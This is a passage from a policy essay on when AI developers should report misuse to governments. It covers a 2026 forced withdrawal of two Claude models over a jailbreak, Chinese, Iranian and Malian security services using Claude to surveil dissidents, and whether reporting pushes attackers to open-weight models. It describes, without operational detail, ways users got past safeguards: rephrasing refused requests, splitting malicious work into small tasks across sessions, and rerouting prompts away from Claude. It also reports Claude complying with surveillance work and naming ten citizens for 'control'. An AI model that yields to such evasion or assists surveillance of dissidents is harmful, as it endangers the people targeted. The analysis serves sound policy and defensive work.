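| Hersman | A new classified centre that companies help govern | Threat intelligence, joint analysis and classified tests of their models |
| Rosen and Covino | CAISI, with ODNI combining industry reports and classified intelligence | Threat information at suitable levels of classification |
| CSET | Existing agencies, with the Frontier Model Forum as a possible contact point | Intelligence, security advice and tests that use classified data |
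| Egan and colleagues | CAISI, and an AI threat-sharing centre under DHS that includes AI companies | Shared threat data and joint exercises |

Hersman's proposed centre is the best suited to the pox virus case, because its staff would have security clearances and secure computers for comparing a developer's findings with secret intelligence. But it would take the longest to build. CAISI already works with AI companies, but it received only $10–20 million in the 2025 financial year. Egan and colleagues want $59.2 million a year for it, and Rosen and Covino want at least $84 million.

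The proposals also differ on whether sharing should stay voluntary. Egan and colleagues want the government to prepare a plan for mandatory reporting in case voluntary sharing fails. Hersman prefers to make sharing safer for companies by protecting them from liability and banning the use of shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Export control laws currently restrict the transfer of information that could help someone build a weapon. According to Hersman, a developer that shares such findings risks penalties, so it may be safer for the developer not to report them.

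Hersman would exclude "identifiable user logs" from what companies share. This protects users, but the government may need the laboratory's name to match a case to its intelligence. The developer could first send an anonymous description, and the centre would ask for the laboratory's name only if the description matched something it already knew. The centre would need a legal order to obtain a person's name. This follows the calculation above, in which a weak suspicion justified sharing a description but not names.

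The ban on law enforcement use also needs an exception for emergencies. If the centre learned that someone in the United States was about to release a pathogen, it would have to tell the police.

Information is likely to flow more easily to the government than back to companies. CSET acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal a source. Hersman expects only a few company employees, all US citizens, to get security clearances, and suggests that agencies prepare less secret versions of their reports for employees without them. When a developer reports on a laboratory, a short reply such as "no known link to a weapons programme, moderate confidence" would often be enough.

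### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under all of these proposals, developers would be trusting the government with information that may reflect badly on them. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after another company reported a weakness in one of them.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to the administration.

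On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government then called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter that evening barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the process was not transparent or fair. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

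The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials insisted that it unlocked dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026), and one told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

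Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Other experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. If other models could do the same things, removing Fable did little to stop attackers.

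A source told Axios that the decision may have had more to do with Anthropic's poor relations with the White House than with the jailbreak. The Defense Department had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. The government's motive is unclear from the public evidence, but the suspicion alone may deter a developer from sharing information.

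The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless requests more often. On the same day, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to send it threat intelligence reports before publishing them.

### When the recipient is also the regulator

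Amazon supplied the information, which concerned a model's safeguards, so the government did not punish Anthropic for reporting a user. But a developer that reports a biological case may also reveal weaknesses in its own safeguards, as with a hacking case, and the limits that CISA 2015 places on regulators do not apply to biological reports.

Even a small risk of regulatory action could outweigh the benefit of sharing. In the earlier example, an anonymous report with a 1% chance of being right had an average net benefit of only about 0.04C, or 4% of the harm of wrongly naming a scientist. If the developer expects reporting to harm it more than that, it will prefer to stay silent. Losing its best model for more than two weeks would do far more harm, so a very small chance of that could be enough to deter it from reporting.

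Pressure from a regulator can also make a developer report too much. Bove points out that Anthropic faced the threat of another shutdown as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might give the government names it would otherwise withhold, to show that it takes security seriously. If its suspicions were wrong, the scientists it named would bear most of the harm.

Mandatory reporting would not entirely solve either problem. It would stop developers from withholding cases they had found, but a developer could still avoid finding cases by monitoring less. A developer that feared penalties for missing a case would probably report almost everything.

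It would help to separate the body that receives reports from the one that can restrict a model. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, and CSET even suggests the department's export control bureau as a possible recipient of sensitive information. Hersman, who calls the government's handling of the June episode "seemingly punitive and arbitrary", would put a firewall between the fusion centre and regulators. Congress should write that firewall into law, because an administration could abandon one that was only a policy whenever it wanted to restrict a company.

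The firewall should not hide serious safety failures from regulators altogether. Congress could bar regulators from punishing a company based on its own report, but let them act on failures they find through their own tests. They should also have to show the company their evidence and give it time to respond, except in an emergency. In June, Anthropic could at least publish its objections and call on outside experts, which a scientist named in a classified report could not do.

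The June order may also make discrimination by nationality easier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. A developer that collects this information to comply with export rules could also use it to decide whose biology questions to investigate. Developers should keep nationality data from their threat investigators unless the investigators have a specific need for it.

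## Police and intelligence units that used Claude to monitor dissidents

A developer that suspects a user of a crime can normally tell the police in the user's country, but in several cases Anthropic described in September 2026, the user appeared to be the police. Security units in China and Iran, and contractors for such units, used Claude to monitor dissidents at home and abroad.

Researchers call a state's efforts to silence its critics abroad transnational repression. Ronald Deibert directs Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on activists. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, his written testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Deibert (2026) warned that data on where exiles live and travel can help a state prepare to assault, kidnap or murder them.

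### Three cases from China and Iran

| Case | Suspected actor | Confidence | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-14021 | Municipal police and state security units in China | None stated | Petitioners and rights defenders in China, Hong Kong democracy figures, Uyghur groups, Western human rights organisations |
| GTG-14022 | A Chinese contractor with government clients | Medium | Dissidents, diaspora communities, religious groups, labour and student activists, Taiwanese politicians |
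| GTG-34007 | Two units tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies | High | People in Iran, and opposition and diaspora accounts |

GTG-14021 covers three operations. In the first, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. The unit also tracked "Teacher Li", an account that publishes protest footage from inside China. In the second, a user asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it wrote guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing a complaint, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. In the third, a local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues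 could do the same.

The evidence that these users worked for the state is stronger in some cases than in others. An outsider presumably could not query a government surveillance database. But Anthropic calls the user who named the 10 citizens a police academy student in one place and a police academic in another. A student's exercise would endanger those citizens less than instructions for local officers would. Two of the operations used the same commercial VPN exit point, which is weak evidence that they were connected because the VPN company's other customers may use it too.

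The user in GTG-14022 had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials, with a score for political sensitivity. Officials probably read the briefings whether the user was a contractor or a state body, so the distinction makes little difference to the people in them. It would matter to a government considering sanctions against a company.

The Iranian units used 16 accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, built a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed data into a shared system called Arman. Each person's file there held their national ID, beliefs and criminal record, and had a tab labelled "action". Anthropic found that one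 unit had the system's source code, and also found evidence that the users were carrying out tasks for senior officials. These findings make Anthropic's high confidence easier to understand here than in the GTG-1002 espionage case.

### What Anthropic recorded about disclosure

In all three entries, Anthropic said it had banned the accounts and was working on detecting similar activity. It did not mention telling a government, a social media company or a target. In its introduction to the surveillance cases, Anthropic said only that it shared intelligence "as appropriate" when an operation had effects beyond Claude, so it may have warned someone without saying so in the entries.

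In other cases, Anthropic was more specific about whom it told. When an Iranian user compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces, Anthropic shared intelligence with government authorities. When a commercial vendor built a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, Anthropic gave indicators to partners who track such vendors. Perhaps Anthropic was quicker to contact a government when the targets were American sailors. But the US government was also the obvious one to warn about a threat to its navy, whereas exiles live in many countries and some trust no government.

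Bans alone do little to protect people whom a security service has already identified. The Iranian unit, for example, still has its list of 39 accounts. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

### Which government should the developer tell?

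Telling the user's own government would be pointless or dangerous in these cases. It would show the Chinese or Iranian authorities how much Anthropic could see, and might expose an official who had revealed too much to Claude. In a country with independent courts, a prosecutor or privacy regulator might act against a police unit that broke the law, so the developer should contact one of them and avoid the police force under suspicion.

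If the targets live abroad, the government of the country where they live is usually best placed to protect them, but no foreign police force can protect the 10 citizens named for "control" in China. Even for targets abroad, help is unreliable. Deibert testified that when victims interviewed by Citizen Lab's researchers had complained to the police, their complaints typically led to nothing. Some victims felt that security services, such as Canada's intelligence agency CSIS, treated them more as potential sources than as people who needed help. Citizen Lab's *Transnational Repression in the Age of Upheaval* (2026) adds that Canada's pursuit of closer ties with autocracies puts diaspora members at risk.

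Anthropic's home government, the United States, can compare a report with its own intelligence and warn allies. Under President Biden, the FBI made transnational repression a priority, and prosecutors charged people who had threatened or spied on exiles for foreign governments. Deibert, a fierce critic of the Trump administration, argues that the country has since become "a major enabler" of such repression, in part by deporting Iranians, Chinese and Russians to the states they had fled. If one of the 39 accounts belongs to an Iranian seeking asylum in the United States, a file on that person's opinions and contacts could reach immigration officials. The developer can describe the Iranian units' methods and accounts without naming the people they were watching.

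Reporting to an international body could put dissidents at risk. China and Iran both belong to INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and Tech Policy Press' *How AI is powering transnational repression* warns that INTERPOL and several UN agreements can give repressive governments sensitive information about dissidents. A smaller group of democracies would be safer. The G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, which Canada hosts, helps member states detect and respond to foreign interference and disinformation. It could pass on a warning that concerned several countries, though local police would still have to act on it.

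Deibert distinguishes foreign interference, which is aimed at a state, from transnational repression, which is aimed at a person and whose perpetrators may not care which country that person lives in. Governments that treat repression as a national security matter tend to keep it secret, so the victim may not be told. Before sharing a case, a developer should therefore ask whether the recipient will warn the victim.

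### The march in Vancouver

The state security bureau in GTG-14021 asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also asked about venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and for screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic called this "pre-operational" intelligence, meaning scouting locations before an operation. But organisers often publish march routes, and the bureau may have wanted the route only for a daily briefing. Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) noted in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* that Anthropic's report does not show that such reconnaissance led to physical attacks.

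What Canadian authorities could have done depends on when they heard:

- With a week's notice, police could have met the organisers, who could have moved the gathering point or advised marchers to cover their faces.
- With a few hours' notice, police could have sent officers to both ends of the route and looked out for people following marchers or photographing their faces.
- After the march, investigators could have asked participants whether anyone had followed them or contacted their relatives in China.

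Police could not have arrested officials in China, and photographing a public march is generally legal. A warning would therefore have helped mostly by protecting the marchers, so it needed to come before they gathered.

A warning could have been justified even if the suspicion was probably wrong. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the bureau planned to send someone to the march, and that warning the police and organisers would do 20 times as much good if the suspicion was right as harm if it was wrong. Sharing would then be worthwhile at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%. A mistaken warning would do little harm because it would accuse nobody in Canada. It would only need to give the date and places and explain that a Chinese security bureau probably asked about them, and it could leave out the bureau's profiles of activists. The main danger is that frightened organisers might cancel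 the march, which is presumably what the bureau wanted.

CISA 2015 would not have protected Anthropic for sending this warning, because the request involved no hacking and Canada is a foreign government. Anthropic would also have had to choose whom to warn. York Regional Police, the one force Deibert praises for its work on transnational repression, is in Ontario, so the Vancouver police would have had to act on the warning themselves.

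Anthropic has not published the dates of the request or the march, or said whether it told anyone in Canada. It stopped the surveillance operations described in its report between January and July 2026 and published the report on 10 September, at least 41 days after stopping the last one. If its investigators found the request only after the march, a better sharing policy would not have helped the marchers, but faster detection might have. In one of the three GTG-14021 operations, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

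### Warning the targets

A developer can also warn the people under surveillance, whether or not it tells a government. Google, Apple and WhatsApp do this for their own users. Google has told users that "government-backed attackers may be trying to steal your password", while acknowledging that this could be a false alarm. It does not reveal what alerted it, and it sends the notices in batches so that attackers cannot work out when it detected them. In January 2025, WhatsApp notified about 90 people that it believed a spyware company had attacked their devices. It publicly named Paragon as the company, but did not name the customer that had chosen the targets.

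In late October 2026, Apple began sending a new round of notices about "mercenary spyware", which companies sell to governments. Apple told recipients it had warned users in 99 countries but did not name an attacker or region, so they had to guess who had targeted them (Smalley, 2026, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*). Ragıp Soylu, a journalist in Turkey who had received his third notice that year, blamed "likely state actors". Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese filmmaker, noticed that his notice came days after the release of his documentary on the 2024 pager explosions in Lebanon, but acknowledged he had no concrete evidence of a connection to other events around that time.

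The notices at least prompt some people to speak up and seek help. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that Apple had made its notices more visible in August and that, judging by the targets who had come forward, the change seemed to be working. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it leaves out people who ignored a notice or were too frightened to mention it. It also doesn't show how many attacks the notices prevented.

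Notifying targets is harder for AI developers because the targets may not be their users. Anthropic may know an activist's name or social media handle without having a safe way to reach them, and a message from a stranger about Chinese surveillance looks a lot like phishing. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (Pundyk et al., 2026) therefore recommends notifying whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. In the Iranian case, Anthropic could instead give the 39 account handles to the social network, which could send its own notices.

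Some warnings would put the recipient in more danger. If one of the 10 people in China received a message from an American AI company, the police might read it and treat it as evidence of foreign contacts. Even people in safer countries may respond to a vague warning by withdrawing from public life. ECNL (2026), a European group that works on civil society law, cites research in which 40% of women journalists who reported digital threats or harassment had since stopped covering certain stories. A useful notice would explain what the surveillance involved and what the recipient can do. It should also name the suspected state, with a confidence level, because a Uyghur in Turkey may need to know whether relatives in Xinjiang are at risk.

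Targets may later want a developer's logs as evidence in court. In January 2026, the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to the dissident Ghanem Al-Masarir, whose phones were hacked with spyware. Citizen Lab had discovered the hacking in 2018, so a developer that deleted a banned user's logs after two years would have had none left to offer in a case that took this long. Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to preserve evidence of transnational repression. The logs also contain profiles of the targets, so a company that keeps them should restrict access and not hand them over routinely.

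### When the suspect is a friendly government

An American company can report Chinese or Iranian officials to Washington fairly easily, but the choice is harder if the suspected abuser is a US ally or the US government itself.

Anthropic has accused officials of at least one American partner, the United Arab Emirates, over the influence campaign mentioned earlier. The user had also compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists. Anthropic said it shared indicators with other companies, but did not mention warning the European Parliament or any government. Its surveillance cases include no Western police force or intelligence agency. That may be because none misused Claude, or because Anthropic looks harder at countries where it doesn't offer its service.

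Anthropic can ban Chinese and Iranian users without deciding whether their surveillance was lawful, because having an account already breaks its regional restrictions. A police department in Ohio, however, may be a legitimate customer with a warrant, and telling its target could ruin a proper investigation. After WhatsApp's notices in 2025, an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that Italy's intelligence services had used Paragon's spyware on activists who help migrants, and found that they had legal authorisation. The notices exposed surveillance that Italian law allowed, but they also led to public scrutiny that the activists could not have sought before they knew they were targets.

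Developers can use human rights standards to treat these cases consistently. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding. Under them, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if a government fails to do so. A company that contributes to an abuse should help to remedy it, while one linked to it only through a business relationship should use whatever influence it has to reduce the harm. Anthropic arguably contributed, though unintentionally, when Claude wrote the guidance on the 10 Chinese citizens. The principles do not require Anthropic to tell a government, and any public disclosure should not endanger the people affected.

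Pundyk and colleagues base their recommendations on these principles and want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat. They praised the detail in Anthropic's report but could not assess what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were finding, because reporting is not standardised. OpenAI has also encountered the problem, and in February 2026 it described a user who knew about operations against dissidents around the world. As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response to the recommendations from any of the four companies.

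A developer could decide more consistently if it asked, for every government, whether the targets are suspected of a crime or only of holding unwelcome opinions, and whether an independent court approved the surveillance. It could then publish how many suspected state users it found in each country and how often it alerted an authority or a target. These figures would show whether it applied its rules to allies as well as rivals.

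If the suspect is a US agency, reporting to that agency would achieve little. The developer could refuse the work and take its evidence to the agency's inspector general or a congressional committee. It might face serious consequences for doing so, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. A developer should therefore decide, before it has a contract or a release date to lose, which outside body it would contact.

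## Mali's surveillance platform and the move to open-weight models

Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE), has a surveillance platform that was built with Claude but runs without it. Anthropic, which calls the case GTG-50027, traced the work to a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude in place of a team of engineers. The platform, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

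Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, identify people who use encryption or VPNs, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

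Anthropic banned the account, which interrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the platform. ANSE runs the platform on its own premises with local language models, which Anthropic cannot see or switch off. These are presumably open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though Anthropic did not name them.

Other users have also built tools with Claude that work without it. A Chinese defence researcher wrote software for planning attacks on air defences and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Missile engineers in northern Yemen built an offline simulation toolkit before Anthropic banned them. In such cases, a ban is most useful before the user finishes building the tool.

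Reporting the consultant to the Malian government would have been pointless, because the government was the customer. A foreign government might have considered sanctions if told. By publishing its account, Anthropic at least warned Malians that using a VPN can attract attention. Anthropic did not say whether it told anyone privately.

An intelligence service has an obvious reason to keep intercepted calls on its own computers, and nothing suggests that ANSE chose local models because it feared being reported. But the case shows how little a developer can do about a malicious user who no longer needs its model, and some people worry that reporting will lead more malicious users to switch to local models.

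### The displacement argument

The argument that reporting causes displacement has four steps:

1. Malicious users learn that AI developers report people like them to governments.
2. They expect to be exposed if they stay.
3. They move to open-weight models that they run themselves.
4. Developers and governments lose sight of them.

If all four steps hold for enough users, a policy meant to inform governments leaves them knowing less.

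The first step is partly true, because AI developers publish threat reports and describe their referral policies. But users encounter refusals directly and have to read about reporting. The developers of the virology platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 described their academic customers as sensitive to Claude's safety blocks, and they designed the service around those blocks. Anthropic did not mention that they had any concern about governments.

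Whether users expect exposure depends on who they are. A fraudster in Ohio has good reason to fear a police referral, while a hacker who works for the Russian state is unlikely to be arrested at home, though exposure could still ruin an operation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, questioned at a conference in August 2026 whether hackers would want to work somewhere they might be watched. That concern applies to any developer that monitors its users, even one that never contacts a government.

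The third step is the weakest, because a worried user has easier options than running a model themselves. They can hide behind a proxy reseller, use stolen API keys or open another account. They can also send only their riskiest requests elsewhere, or switch to another company's closed model with weaker safeguards. Developers can still detect some of this activity, although they may struggle to identify the user.

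The fourth step is true of conversations but not of everything else. A hacker with a private model still has to break into someone's network, where the victim may notice. Anyone who rents computing power to run the model leaves records with the provider. Investigators can sometimes read the hackers' own files too. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from threat actors' computers. A biological weapons programme might leave no such traces before an outbreak, so losing sight of its conversations would be more serious.

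### Separating bans, private reports and publication

Banning a user, reporting them confidentially and publishing the case give malicious users different information:

| Action | What users find out | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The user learns at once that the account is closed | The user opens a new account or goes elsewhere |
| Confidential report | The user usually learns nothing unless an authority acts | The user has no new reason to leave |
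| Publication | Anyone can learn what the developer noticed | Users who have not been caught may hide better or leave |

Banning a user already forces them off the developer's service, so reporting them as well can do little more to push them toward open-weight models. The risk of being reported mainly affects malicious users the developer has not caught. These users already risk losing their accounts, so the effect of reporting depends on how many more of them leave because they also risk a report. Counting banned users who switched to open-weight models would not measure this.

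Publication can also teach attackers how to evade safeguards. Anthropic disclosed that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks across several sessions. This information can help other AI developers fix similar weaknesses, but it can also help attackers exploit them. An AI developer can reduce this danger by sending a government the full account immediately and publishing it later without details of how it detects misuse.

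The case of the virology platform comes closest to a before-and-after test of a ban. The platform's operator returned within days of the bans and the report to governments, even though Anthropic had also helped take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

The platform could already send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, the developer changed the routing to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The operator moved the prompts that Claude would block and kept using Claude for other work. Refusals explain why the operator moved these prompts better than the report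 to governments does, because the operator had started diverting prompts before Anthropic reported anything.

### What threat actors did in 2025 and 2026

Many threat actors use several models at once. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google found a Chinese-linked espionage group using a tool called CC Switch to query Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude to hold the conversations, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. The studio seems to have chosen each model for a particular job, so using several providers is not in itself evidence that someone is fleeing enforcement, although it does make leaving any one provider easier.

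Hackers also use open-weight models. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) warned that attackers had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware in real operations. One example was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used to steal files. The malware used open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to generate the commands it needed (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Because the models ran on another company's service, that company could potentially detect the activity. APT28 could have avoided this only by running a model on its own computers.

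By August 2026, researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud were describing a wider move to open-weight models. Cybersecurity Dive attributed the move to the guardrails on closed models and did not mention reports to governments. A Russian news site went further in June with an article titled *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse") (Antipov, 2026). Its subtitle gave the reason as the ideal digital weapon having turned out to be too well behaved.

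Plenty of evidence suggests that malicious actors are not abandoning closed models en masse. In September, Google reported that threat actors were using both commercial and open-weight models to research vulnerabilities and develop malware (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*). One Chinese-linked group tried to use Gemini to design an automated hacking framework. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that average underground prices for stolen accounts on Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled that year. Bans may have made working accounts scarce, or more criminals may want them, but either way many buyers would rather pay for a closed model than download an open one.

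Some sellers pass off closed models as private ones. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers may have wrongly thought they had escaped monitoring. In May, Google found threat actors seeking anonymous access to premium models, which suggests that many were trying to keep using these models while hiding from their developers.

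Agent frameworks could make switching models easier. These programs divide an attack into tasks and pass them to one or more models, so an attacker can replace the model and keep the rest. In September, Google had not yet seen hackers use a fully autonomous system to exploit previously unknown flaws in real targets. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on intrusions that used agent frameworks. By November, Google was reporting that an AI framework had autonomously weaponised flaws in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). This is evidence of growing capability, but it does not show why attackers chose a particular model.

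Anthropic's own figures also don't suggest that malicious users are leaving in large numbers. It found that a growing number of threat actors were using AI for cyber operations, and that the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year (Anthropic). But Anthropic studied its own users, so it could not count those who had left, and the share rated medium or high risk could have risen because less serious offenders had gone elsewhere.

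Google's reports are broader, since they cover other companies' tools and draw on investigations of break-ins, but they still mostly describe threat actors who were caught. They show that hackers use open-weight models and that many still want closed ones, but not how many switched because a developer banned them, refused their requests or reported someone to a government.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

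A malicious user who switches to an open-weight model loses more capability when closed models are much better. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had found a substantial gap in September, when the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Those measurements are now more than a year old, but the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind.

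A gap of a few months may matter little to someone who needs phishing emails, which older models already write well, but it matters more to someone trying to find unknown flaws in a well-defended network. Open-weight models are still becoming more dangerous despite the gap. If they are less than a year behind, today's should roughly match the version of Claude that carried out most of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025.

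Average scores probably understate the practical disadvantages of switching. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and those that fit on a laptop are weaker. Users who rent access to a large open-weight model avoid the hardware cost, but the host may monitor them.

The behaviour of Chinese AI companies also suggests that the gap was still noticeable in mid-2026. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make some of the leading open-weight models, were secretly answering some of their customers' requests with Claude. They also wanted Claude's answers for training, so the gap may not have been their only reason for using it. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but it never succeeded.

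An illustrative calculation shows how the gap affects the case for reporting. Suppose a developer catches 30% of its malicious users, and banning a caught user prevents 20% of the harm that user would otherwise do. Banning then prevents 6% of the total harm (0.30 × 0.20). If reporting users as well as banning them raises the 20% to 50%, and nobody leaves, the two together prevent 15% (0.30 × 0.50).

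The reporting policy could drive some malicious users to open-weight models. If those models are just as useful to them, the developer prevents none of their harm. Reporting then does more good than banning alone only if fewer than 60% of malicious users leave. At 60%, reporting would prevent 6% of the harm (0.40 × 15%), the same as banning alone. If a weaker model makes the users who leave at least 6% less harmful, reporting does no worse than banning alone even if everyone leaves. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection when open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones.

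The calculation assumes that the users who leave are typical, but careful users will probably leave first. The loss is smaller if the developer would never have caught them anyway, which is possible. However, if they are also the most dangerous, losing even a few could matter more than keeping many careless ones.

### Leaving an account open under watch

A developer can also delay the ban and watch the account. A banned user may return under an identity the developer doesn't recognise, or move to a model it can't monitor. Watching the account may help investigators identify victims and accomplices, or learn who ordered the work. Anthropic does something like this with resellers. It tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so it can remove the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

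Further observation of the virology platform gave Anthropic more information. When the platform's users came back, they had Claude edit results from the research on the chikungunya virus, so Anthropic learned that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus as removing functions, whereas the original application had sought to enhance it. Anthropic had not left the accounts open deliberately, so the case doesn't prove that watching works better than banning. But a government that received only the original application would have known less about the research.

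A developer that waits to learn more risks knowingly letting its model help a criminal. In one theft that Anthropic investigated, attackers extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company. Investigators who waited a day to learn more about such a group might watch it rob hundreds of organisations. In Mali, every extra week of access could have helped ANSE find its critics. The victims would not have agreed to take that risk, and most would never learn that the developer could have acted sooner.

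Restricting the account can reduce the danger without alerting the user as clearly as a ban would, since malicious users are used to refusals. The developer could block harmful requests and still allow harmless ones. But a hacker who needs only ordinary programming help could still do damage, and a user whose requests start failing may leave anyway.

A developer should therefore watch an account only if it can withhold the dangerous help and warn anyone who is at immediate risk. It should also have a specific question to answer, a recipient who can use the answer and a date by which it will ban the account. These conditions would rule out watching most active break-ins but might allow watching a slow research project. If a government agency asks for more time, the developer should apply the same conditions, because the agency may care more about its investigation than about the victims.

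### Measuring displacement

To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow the same threat actors across several services. AI developers could compare technical traces of banned users and publish how many returned, appeared at another company or disappeared. Those who disappeared might have moved to an open-weight model, hidden themselves better or stopped, and the developers' records alone would not show which.

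Police and security companies could fill part of that gap with evidence from hackers' computers. For each computer, they could record which models the hacker used, whether those models ran locally, and whether the hacker switched models after a refusal, a ban or a published report. Biasini's logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, so they can't be used to estimate what share of hackers use local models. A useful sample would include every seized or exposed machine, whatever software was on it.

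To separate the effect of reporting from that of stricter safeguards, researchers would need to compare similar developers. Suppose one announces that it will report more users to governments but leaves its refusals and bans unchanged, while the other changes nothing. If the share of hackers' machines running local models rises by 12 percentage points among the first developer's former users and by 9 points among the second's, the announcement may account for about 3 points. Researchers would need to repeat this with several announcements, because hackers also switch when a better open-weight model comes out.

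Messages on criminal forums could help explain why hackers move to open-weight models, although hackers may boast or lie there. Complaints about refusals would suggest a different reason from warnings that a company talks to the FBI. Developers could also help by publishing the dates of bans and policy changes, and the number of reports they send to governments, without identifying users.

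## The Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account was banned but not reported

A banned user can open another account with the same company. Jesse Van Rootselaar did this after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI had considered reporting her to the police but decided against it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself.

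### From the ban to the shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account to staff, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some employees thought her messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. The company banned the account but made no referral. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police.

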